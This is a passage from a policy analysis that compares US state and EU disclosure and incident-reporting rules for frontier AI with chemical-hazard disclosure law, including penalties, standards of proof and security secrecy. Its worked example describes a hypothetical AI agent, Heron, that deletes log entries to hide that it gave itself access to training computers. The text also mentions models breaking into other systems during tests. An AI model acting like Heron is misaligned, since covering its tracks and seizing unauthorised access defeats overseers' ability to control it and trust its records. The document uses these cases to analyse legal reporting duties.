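- a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

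Only the last part of the definition covers a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not meet the first part. The break-ins that Anthropic described in its prospectus, in which models entered other organisations' systems during tests, would probably not count either, unless a model had also deceived Anthropic.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires them to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and developers there report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states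 require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### One release and one incident

Suppose a company called Larkfield, which had revenue of $900 million in 2026, has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its staff start using Heron in January 2027. Larkfield does not have to publish anything about Heron yet, but its next quarterly summaries to California and New York must cover any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

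Larkfield must publish a transparency report by the time it starts selling access to Heron on 10 March, and one report can meet both states' requirements. In it, Larkfield might explain that Heron gave novices some help in planning a biological attack, that this fell below the danger threshold in its framework, and that an outside evaluator ran two of the six tests. Larkfield doesn't need either state's approval to release Heron. On 2 April it raises its threshold, so it has until 2 May to publish the revised framework and explain the change.

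On Monday 3 May, an engineer notices gaps in the logs of a Heron agent that does research inside Larkfield. By 3 p.m. on Thursday, the company's security team has established that the agent deleted the entries to hide that it had given itself access to the computers that train the company's models. Nobody was testing the agent for deception, and nobody has been hurt.

Only the fourth part of the definition could apply, so Larkfield has to judge whether the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If Larkfield concludes on Thursday afternoon that the episode does, the New York report is due by 3 p.m. on Sunday 9 May. California's is due by 21 May, if Thursday counts as the day of discovery. If Larkfield decides that the risk has not materially increased, it files nothing, and the states would learn of the episode only if an employee or someone else who noticed told them.

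If the team instead found on Friday that the agent was inside a hospital's network and could switch off ventilators, Larkfield would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

The two laws do not require Larkfield to tell its customers or the public in any of these cases. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A reader of the annual reports might learn that one developer had a case of deception, but not that it was Larkfield. The paint factory, by contrast, had to report its chlorine leak immediately to officials who had a plan for alerting the neighbours.

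### Penalties, audits and whistleblowers

In California, New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty would equal about ten hours of Larkfield's revenue. In California and New York, these penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

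New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who they are and who owns them, keep it up to date and pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day its statement is missing, and will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office can also write new rules on reporting and publication, so the Act's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

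Unlike EPCRA and Proposition 65, the AI transparency laws do not let private groups enforce the disclosure duties. New York's Act expressly creates no private right to sue. This avoids the settlement industry that grew up around Proposition 65, but enforcement will depend on whether three attorneys general have enough staff and expertise.

Illinois's auditors will provide some of that expertise. They must evaluate whether a company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to a briefing by MS Law Group. The company must publish a summary. An auditor could catch Larkfield claiming six tests when it ran four, but Larkfield would still write its own framework, and a company could pass the audit with an undemanding one.

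Employees may be the most likely source of information about an incident that a company has decided not to report. California protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If a company punishes one of these employees for speaking up, the employee can sue, which is the main exception to the rule that only the state enforces SB 53.

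The engineer who noticed the gaps in Heron's logs might not qualify if safety was not part of the job, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of lawbreaking. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general employment law. Illinois adds stronger internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

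### The European rules

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it includes much more than mass death and billion-dollar damage.

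The Act also regulates conduct more directly by requiring developers to test their models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, and keep the models secure. American developers must describe how they do these things and follow that description, while a European regulator can assess whether the work was good enough.

The EU's AI Act makes less information public. It requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but most of the safety information goes to the EU's AI Office. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers send the office their safety framework and a safety report on each model, and publish summaries of these only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

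Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines of 2 days for severe disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers must report the theft of model weights as a security breach even if nobody has been hurt, which American law would not require.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €900 million could be fined up to €27 million.

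| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025 for new models, fines from August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
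| Published | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports, audit summaries | Training-content summary, some safety summaries under the code |
| For government only | Incident reports, summaries on internal use | Incident reports, summaries on internal use | Incident reports, summaries on internal use | Technical documentation, incident reports, full safety reports under the code |
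| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can take action | Attorney general; whistleblowers over retaliation | Attorney general; state office over missing statements | Attorney general | European Commission |
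| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff, anonymous channel | General employment law only | Internal reporting duties | EU whistleblower directive |

### Should federal law override the states?

The federal government spent much of the past year trying to limit these state laws. In a December 2025 order, the White House threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out. That would take a court ruling or action by Congress.

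In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its disclosure rules were in some respects broader than the states'. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, though the draft left out deception by a model. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

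The sponsors narrowed the override in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party.

The bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By contrast, a Senate draft in September combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

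In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December members had put forward three main proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares. None would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing. They would also let the government block a dangerous model, which no state disclosure law does.

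- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would check the models. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would also use independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

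Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not face the main requirements until July 2028. But the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately.

Chemical law offers a precedent for each side of the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Hazard Communication Standard displaced stricter state rules for workers, while EPCRA left state community right-to-know laws in force. A single national rule saves companies from having to follow several, and Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork of state AI laws. But complying with the patchwork is still fairly cheap, because one framework and one system card can serve all three states. New York may also accept incident reports filed under a federal rule at least as strict as its own, and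 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement that extends to audits. These provisions would remove much of the duplication without a federal override, so the stronger reason for an override would be to stop states from going further.

California may soon do so. In November, a report commissioned by Newsom called for the state to have the power to cap AI systems' ability to improve themselves and to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October under the Director of National Intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit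 requirement begins. The three federal proposals will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

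## How sure must a regulator be before requiring a warning?

A regulator that waits for certainty may warn people after the harm is done, but acting on every suspicion will cause over-warning. American chemical law has tried several standards of proof between those extremes, which differ in how much evidence they require and who judges it.

### One positive study, or all the evidence

Until 2012, one good study could be enough to classify a chemical as hazardous under OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard. The standard required statistically significant evidence from "at least one positive study conducted in accordance with established scientific principles". The study could be on animals, because OSHA told companies to use animal results to predict effects on workers. Tests on cells alone were generally not enough. Manufacturers also had to treat a chemical as at least a potential carcinogen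 if the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) or the US National Toxicology Program listed it.

This standard catches hazards early, but the more a chemical is studied, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Suppose a chemical is harmless and each study has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding harm. After 20 independent studies, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. Waiting for most studies to agree can instead delay a warning about a real hazard. If a chemical is dangerous but each study has only an even chance of detecting the harm, the results could look mixed for years.

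Since 2012 companies have had to consider the "weight of evidence". OSHA's 2026 instructions to inspectors define this as all the scientific data taken together, including both positive and negative results from animal experiments, studies of people and well-documented case reports. Under OSHA's criteria, a single well-conducted positive study still "may justify classification", but a company can now argue that other evidence outweighs it.

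A company can also dispute the cancer lists. It may adopt a finding by IARC or the National Toxicology Program, or treat it as one piece of evidence in its own assessment. ISHN's *OSHA's overlooked gift to the chemical industry*, a trade magazine article, objects that inspectors could previously check a label against the lists and cite the company if the warning was missing. Its example is acrylonitrile, an ingredient of rubber and plastics, whose cancer classification the industry contests. Weighing all the evidence should give more accurate answers than counting one study, but the manufacturer does the weighing and has a commercial interest in the result.

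### How a chemical gets onto California's list

Proposition 65 leaves much less to the manufacturer. California can list a chemical as a carcinogen if the state's own experts find that valid scientific testing has "clearly shown" that it causes cancer, or if a state or federal agency has formally required a cancer label. It can also list a chemical that has been identified as a carcinogen by any of the five bodies the experts consider authoritative (IARC, the National Toxicology Program, EPA, the FDA and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health). The state's Labor Code requires California to list substances that IARC identifies as human or animal carcinogens, even if OEHHA's own scientists disagree.

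IARC classifies substances as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). It assesses only the hazard, not the risk at the doses people encounter. California at first listed only chemicals with evidence from human studies, but a state court later held that animal evidence was enough.

A chemical that IARC calls "probably" carcinogenic could therefore carry a label saying it was "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Businesses have challenged this change from "probably" to "known" in court.

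### How much scientific agreement the courts require

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. A court will normally uphold a compelled commercial statement if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not too burdensome. If the statement is disputed or misleading, the state must show that requiring it directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts have rejected the warnings for glyphosate, acrylamide and titanium dioxide on these grounds.

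In March 2015, 17 IARC experts classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as probably carcinogenic, based on limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. California listed it in 2017. But EPA and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea had concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer, and OEHHA had twice reached a similar conclusion about glyphosate in drinking water. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a permanent ban on enforcing the warning requirement for glyphosate.

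California had offered several milder versions of the warning. The last one said that IARC considered glyphosate probably carcinogenic, that EPA considered it unlikely to be, and that other authorities had made "similar determinations". The court accepted that each statement might be true but judged the warning by its overall message that glyphosate was unsafe. It also objected that the warning mentioned the reader's "potential risk", when even IARC had found only a hazard.

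The court looked at whether authorities disagreed, without deciding which was right. In 2022 a different panel of the court had set aside part of EPA's finding on glyphosate. The majority in the 2023 case held that this mattered little because EPA still stood by its conclusion. One judge dissented and would have sent the newest warning back to the trial court. She and several outside groups feared that companies could defeat a warning by manufacturing a scientific controversy. The majority thought this concern might have some validity but saw no sign that anyone had manufactured a controversy over glyphosate.

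The evidence against acrylamide was stronger. California listed it as an industrial chemical in 1990, and in 2002 scientists discovered that it also forms when people fry, roast or bake potatoes, grains and coffee. IARC, EPA and the National Toxicology Program consider it a probable or likely human carcinogen. But the FDA, the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society have questioned whether the amounts in food endanger people. An epidemiologist hired by CalChamber reviewed 62 studies of people's diets and found no consistent link between acrylamide in food and cancer.

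The state's experts replied that such studies could easily miss a real effect, because cancer takes decades to develop and people's diets vary and change over time. One of them also pointed to newer studies that did report links with some cancers. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California acknowledged that the state's evidence had improved but still permanently banned the warning. The ruling requires enough scientific agreement, though not complete consensus, that people face a risk at real levels of exposure. Three agencies' findings of a hazard did not meet that standard.

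The evidence that titanium dioxide, a white pigment, causes cancer was weaker still. California listed it in 2011 after IARC called it "possibly carcinogenic", and the listing covers only loose airborne particles small enough to inhale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Follow Science in California and EU to Give Cosmetics Win*. Jackman and Banks's *Sparkle Without Warnings* reports that the same district court struck down the warning for cosmetics on 11 August 2025. Steptoe, a law firm critical of Proposition 65, says the court found the warning misleading because the evidence came only from animals.

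The appeals court has endorsed this approach twice, upholding a preliminary injunction on acrylamide in 2022 and the final judgment on glyphosate in 2023. The final rulings on acrylamide and titanium dioxide come from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow them. But the approach is spreading. In June 2026 the same trial court barred the warning for diethanolamine, another cosmetics ingredient. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026) says industry groups now have "a fairly consistent playbook".

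### Telling the government sooner

A company may have to tell the government about a danger long before anyone could require a label. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. They must inform EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless they know EPA already has the information (EPA, *Substantial Risk Information*).

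"Reasonably supports" is a much lower standard than scientific agreement. If a paint company received a sound study in which a solvent caused birth defects in rats, it would probably have to report the study to EPA within 30 days, even if it doubted that the effect would occur in people. A company does not have to look for dangers, but it is responsible for what a prudent person in its position would know, and deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. Individuals can also be liable. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, all of a company's employees and officers are responsible for reporting unless it has set up an internal procedure, in which case only those who manage the procedure are.

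EPA puts the notices in public databases, where researchers and journalists can look them up, but shoppers see no notice on the product. The company must hand over the information that suggests the chemical might be dangerous, but it does not have to say that the chemical is dangerous.

### A rule for deciding when to warn

A simple calculation shows why the standard of proof should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Let p be the probability that a product is harmful, F the cost of a false warning and M the cost of a missed one. Warning costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the warning is a mistake only if the product is harmless. Staying silent costs p × M. Warning is therefore better when

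p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a false warning does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 99, a regulator should require a warning once the probability that the hazard is real reaches 1 per cent. A regulator that insisted on being 95 per cent sure would stay silent far too often. But a false warning may also make people less attentive to true ones. If that raises its harm to 11 units, the threshold rises to 10 per cent (11 ÷ [11 + 99]).

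M should include only the harm that the warning would prevent. If readers ignore most warnings and a label would prevent a tenth of the 99 units of harm, M is 9.9, and the threshold is about 9 per cent when F is 1. A regulator should therefore want more evidence before requiring a warning that would prevent less harm.

The rule is hard to apply to AI catastrophes because M could be enormous. Suppose a false public warning about a model would cost $10 million. If a missed catastrophe would cost $1 billion, roughly where California's definition begins, the threshold is about 1 per cent. If it would cost $1 trillion, the threshold is about 0.001 per cent. Nobody can estimate the danger from a particular model that precisely, and a regulator following the rule would probably put a warning on every frontier model. Such a warning would not help anyone tell which models are more dangerous, so it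 would prevent little harm, and the true M would be much smaller than $1 trillion.

### Ranking the evidence about AI

AI developers and regulators have no agreed way to estimate p. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk analysis. It explains that nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, assign a probability to each and combine the probabilities, but that this works poorly for frontier AI because a general-purpose system can fail in ways nobody has listed. Most research on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios in words and offers few methods for estimating their probability. California's law and the European code both call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open.

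Some kinds of evidence still deserve more weight than others. The table ranks them by how directly they bear on real harm.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded incidents | That a model contributed to harm, or nearly did, in the real world | The cause may be unclear, and none has been a catastrophe |
| 2. Dangerous-capability tests | That a model can do a harmful task under stated conditions | A failed attempt does not prove that the model is unable to do it |
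| 3. Controlled experiments on behaviour | What makes a model deceive people or disobey instructions | The situation is artificial, and the model may recognise it as a test |
| 4. Forecasts | How the risk could grow, given certain assumptions | Nobody can check them in time |
| 5. Expert or executive opinion | That well-informed people are worried | Outsiders cannot examine the reasons |

The order is only a guide. A careful experiment can be stronger evidence than a vague incident report, just as a good animal study can be stronger than a poor study of people.

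The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus are some of the stronger evidence, because they involved real systems. But they do not show how often a model would break into systems in ordinary use, or that it would go on to cause mass harm.

Capability tests are better at proving danger than safety. Completing a simulated cyberattack once proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a more skilful user or better tools. Even a perfect result is weak evidence against rare dangerous behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one of every 10,000 uses, it would have a 97 per cent chance of completing 300 test runs without doing so (0.9999<sup>300</sup>), but a million uses would produce about 100 dangerous episodes.

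A capability test also covers only part of the path from a model to a disaster. Suppose a biological attack requires four steps, and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one after completing those before it. The novice then has about a 6 per cent chance of completing all four. If a model raises the chance for one step to 90 per cent, the total rises to about 11 per cent. If it does so for all four steps, the total rises to about 66 per cent. A developer that has tested only one step can't tell which case applies. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that link such steps and let analysts update the estimate after new test results or incidents. But the networks need a probability for every link, and experts find it difficult to supply reliable ones.

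The legal standard would determine whether an ambiguous result must be disclosed. The result of the uplift test described earlier would fail the old one-study rule because it is not statistically significant, and it falls far short of the "clearly shown" standard. A duty like section 8(e) might still cover it, since a regulator would want to know about a possible 15-point increase in people's ability to make a weapon.

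Opinion ranks lowest, although the people giving it may have seen models that nobody else has. If a regulator accepted Dario Amodei's estimate of the risk of extinction, p would exceed almost any threshold. But outsiders can't check that figure, and other experts give much lower ones. The estimate also concerns AI in general, so a regulator can't use it to decide which model needs a warning. It is still a good reason to demand tests, whose results would be better evidence for that decision.

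### Could a state require a warning about AI catastrophe?

Under the glyphosate ruling, a compulsory label saying that a model might cause a catastrophe would probably fail. Experts disagree about the probability, and evidence that a model has a dangerous ability shows a hazard, which the courts distinguish from a risk. A developer whose chief executive has publicly warned of extinction would struggle to argue that the label contradicted the company's views, but the court also considers whether scientists agree. A factual statement, such as how many test attacks a model completed, would be more likely to survive, though a court might still object to the overall impression it gave.

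The state AI laws let developers describe their assessments in their own words, which makes the laws easier to defend than a fixed label would be. A recent ruling suggests that this may not be enough. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The court found the blocked law likely unconstitutional, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). A summary of catastrophic risk is more like a climate-risk report than an emissions figure, so a developer could try the same argument against SB 53.

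xAI is already challenging another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A trial judge refused to block that law, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

### Weak evidence to the government, stronger evidence to the public

A regulator can avoid choosing a single standard by requiring a report to the government when the evidence is weak and a public warning when it is stronger. The decision rule supports this, because a false report to officials does not make the public tired of warnings. If F is 1 for a report and 11 for a public warning, and M is 99 for both, a company should report when the probability reaches 1 per cent, and the public should get a warning when it reaches 10 per cent.

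Suppose a regulator starts with a 0.5 per cent probability that a new model could give an attacker serious help. A test is positive for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. One positive result raises the probability to about 4 per cent, enough for a report. A second, independent positive result raises it to about 29 per cent, enough for a warning. If the same team ran both tests with similar questions, the second result would raise the probability much less.

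A regulator could also combine results from several companies. Three developers might each have a test result too ambiguous to publish on its own, and only someone who saw all three would notice the pattern. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend combining tiered disclosure with independent evaluation.

The most serious objection is that officials may not act on what they learn, as happened in Bhopal. Notices under section 8(e) at least go into a public database, whereas California and New York keep AI incident reports confidential. A company could discharge its duty by filing a private report while users and neighbours learn nothing.

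Officials can also suffer from over-warning. In the example above, about 96 of every 100 reports triggered by a single positive test would concern harmless models. An agency with a small staff might start to skim them, especially if companies reported trivial results to protect themselves. Companies that must report only what they already know also have a reason not to run the test.

These objections are reasons for a graded scheme to include mandatory tests, a deadline for the government to respond, and enough staff to read the reports. With those conditions, it seems better than a single standard, which would either keep early signs of danger from everyone or put disputed warnings on every model. The government could also issue the public warning itself. In the glyphosate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that California use its own website or an advertising campaign, which would not force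 a company to say anything it disputes. But fewer people would see a government web page than a product label, and a developer would have less reason to make its model safer to avoid a warning there.

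## What if publishing a risk helps attackers or competitors?

Attackers can read a published warning as easily as neighbours can. Congress and EPA faced this problem in the 1990s, after requiring chemical plants to describe their worst possible accidents. Companies also object that disclosure gives their secrets to competitors, and chemical law has detailed rules on when they may withhold them. AI developers now object to disclosure on both grounds.

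### Chemical plants' worst-case scenarios

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required plants holding large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances to write risk management plans. Beierle explains that each plan had to include the plant's accident history, its prevention and emergency response programmes, and scenarios for a worst-case release and a less extreme one. In the worst-case scenarios, a release at any of about 125 facilities would put at least a million people at risk, and a release at any of another 700 could endanger at least 100,000. These figures count everyone within reach of a dangerous concentration, and even the worst accident would injure only some of them.

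The EPA planned to put the scenarios online, hoping that residents and officials would press plants to become safer. A similar state programme in New Jersey had already encouraged 80 per cent of the state's water treatment plants to reduce or eliminate their chlorine gas within three years.

The chemical industry at first complained that EPA's definition of a worst case exaggerated the danger. The word "terrorist" appears only once in the 32 pages of EPA's 1996 rule that discuss public comments. Then a DuPont official on EPA's advisory committee argued that an online database would help terrorists and saboteurs. This argument suited companies that already disliked the worst-case scenarios, but it could still be correct.

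The committee asked Aegis Research Corporation to study the threat. In 1997 Aegis's analysts listed ten facts a terrorist would want to know and graded the ways of finding them on criteria such as anonymity. They concluded that publishing the scenarios would double the risk of an attack, although the risk would be "still very small". Critics pointed out that the study had no good estimate of the original risk, because nobody had ever attacked an American chemical plant in this way.

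Without that estimate, we can tell little from the doubling about whether to publish. Suppose a successful attack somewhere in the country has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would injure 10,000 people. Doubling the chance would add an average of 10 injuries a year. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, reports in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that accidents at regulated plants have injured 20,150 people or sent them for treatment since 2004, or roughly 900 a year. If publication prevented 2 per cent of those injuries, it would prevent about 18 a year and be worth the risk. But if the original chance of an attack were 1 in 100, publication would add 100 injuries a year and do more harm than good.

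Nine of the committee's ten members still favoured putting the scenarios online, with "speed bumps" to hinder terrorists. Industry representatives took their case to the FBI and Congress. In November 1998, three months after terrorists bombed two American embassies in Africa, EPA gave up its plan. But anyone could have requested the database under freedom-of-information law and posted it, so in August 1999 Congress exempted the scenarios from that law and made unauthorised distribution a crime.

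Under the rules that followed, people could read paper copies in about 50 federal reading rooms after showing identification, but could not photocopy them. They could see the scenarios for all the plants in their own area and, by Beierle's account, for ten others a month. EPA most recently described the limit as ten a year. By early 2002 only 33 people had used the reading rooms, 25 of them in Washington.

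Local emergency planning committees were supposed to be the other source. Researchers interviewed 32 of the best-performing committees and found that almost none had copies of the plans. Some staff were worried about the criminal penalties and weren't sure they were allowed to have copies.

The less sensitive parts of the plans stayed online until EPA removed them after the attacks of September 2001. A private group, OMB Watch, kept a copy of the plans' summaries online. Congress had also ordered the Justice Department to study security at the plants, but the department had not delivered the study by 2003. The tanks were still in place, but residents no longer had easy access to the scenarios.

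### The public tool of 2024

EPA has changed its policy several times since. A 2017 rule required plants to give information about their chemical hazards to anyone who asked, but a 2019 rule cancelled that requirement before it took effect. In 2024 EPA restored it, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. EPA also launched the Public Data Tool, a website with a map and most of the information in the plans, but not the accident scenarios.

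The tool, which covered nearly 12,000 facilities, was online for about a year. EPA took it offline in April 2025 after the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups requested its removal, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to bring back a reduced version of the tool. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would let people search by county or facility name for a plant's chemicals, safety data sheets and accident history, but without a map. Plants would no longer have to answer residents' requests, which EPA estimates would save them $12.8 million a year. EPA also asked for comments on closing the tool permanently, though it acknowledged that this could break freedom-of-information law.

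EPA had not issued a final rule by early December. The law firm Spencer Fane expected one before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). The 2024 rule remains law until EPA replaces it, and plants must start answering their neighbours' requests by 10 May 2027 (Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*).

Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny, two former officials of the federal cybersecurity agency, argue that even the reduced tool would be too open. In a comment to EPA published by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, they say that harmless facts can become dangerous when collected in one place. Gathering information plant by plant would take an attacker time and might attract attention, whereas a searchable database could produce a list of targets in minutes. AI makes such data even easier to analyse. Bean and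 Kolodny also mention Iranian hackers who broke into the controls of Pennsylvania water plants, which typically store chlorine.

Their general point about combining data is sound, but they overstate what the tool would reveal. They say a single search could return the accident scenarios, which EPA's proposal would still keep offline.

Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research*, argue for openness on behalf of a network of researchers who monitor environmental data. They object that EPA bases its security argument on a Justice Department report from 2000, and that accidents are far more common than attacks. They divide the $12.8 million by 11,510 facilities and get an average cost of about $1,112 a year per facility. When a refinery exploded in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, its plan was no longer online. Chernila and Pacenza say this left first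 responders without access too, although the fire department should still have had the chemical inventory that EPCRA requires.

EPA says it knows of no new data linking publication to crime. It cites research that found no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. The accident scenarios were hard to obtain for most of that time, which weakens this evidence. Bean and Kolodny add that a list of known attacks cannot include plots that the authorities stopped and kept secret. Still, the TRI has published the locations and chemicals of thousands of plants since 1989, and EPA says this has not increased security risks.

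The best compromise seems to be publishing what a plant holds and how it has performed, while restricting the detailed scenarios. People then need a local source for the restricted information. EPA's proposed tool would refer them to their local planning committee, but in a 2023 survey about a third of the committees were inactive or of unknown status.

### Trade secrets in chemical law

EPCRA lets a company withhold very little as a trade secret. The company can leave a chemical's specific identity out of its inventory and TRI reports, but it must still name the chemical's general class and report the quantities. It cannot withhold the identity when it reports an accidental release.

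A company that makes a claim must send EPA the hidden name and justify keeping it secret. It has to show that:

- it has protected the secret and told only people such as employees, officials and those bound by confidentiality agreements;
- no other law requires disclosure;
- disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
- competitors could not readily discover the chemical by analysing the product.

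Anyone can petition EPA to review a trade secret claim, and the 1986 Act set a $25,000 penalty for a frivolous claim. The government must also tell the public about the health effects of the hidden chemical. If the paint factory kept a solvent's identity secret, a neighbour could still learn that 2,000 pounds of a solvent had escaped and that it could damage the liver.

The Hazard Communication Standard is looser and lets a manufacturer withhold both an ingredient's identity and its exact percentage from the safety data sheet without asking OSHA first. The manufacturer must still disclose on the sheet that it has withheld information, and must describe the hazards. OSHA's 2024 revision requires a company that withholds the exact percentage to give a range instead, but for mixtures this becomes compulsory only in November 2027. The Third Circuit's 1985 decision prevented companies from hiding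 ingredients that competitors could easily identify, and let workers and their unions request the names of secret ingredients.

Doctors have stronger rights under both laws. In an emergency, the company must immediately tell the treating doctor what the chemical is, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. Outside an emergency, a health professional must explain in writing why they need the name and agree to keep it confidential. EPCRA extends this right to health professionals working for local government, who may want to study a neighbourhood's exposure before anyone falls ill. Bhopal's doctors had no such right, and did not know exactly which gas had poisoned their patients.

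Trade secrets and security secrets need different treatment. Revealing a recipe to competitors would mainly harm the company, so it makes sense to require the company to prove that harm. Attackers could use a disclosed weakness to harm the public, but the company also benefits from hiding its weaknesses, so it has a reason to claim that an embarrassing fact is dangerous to disclose.

### What could an attacker learn from an AI test?

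Most people who want to know whether a model is dangerous do not need the details that would help an attacker most. Suppose evaluators try 400 prompts designed to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and eight succeed. Publishing the 2 per cent success rate would show the public that the safeguards are imperfect without revealing the eight prompts, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

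The table ranks the details of such a test from safest to most dangerous to publish. The ranking is a judgement, and how each detail should be handled would depend on the weapon and the model.

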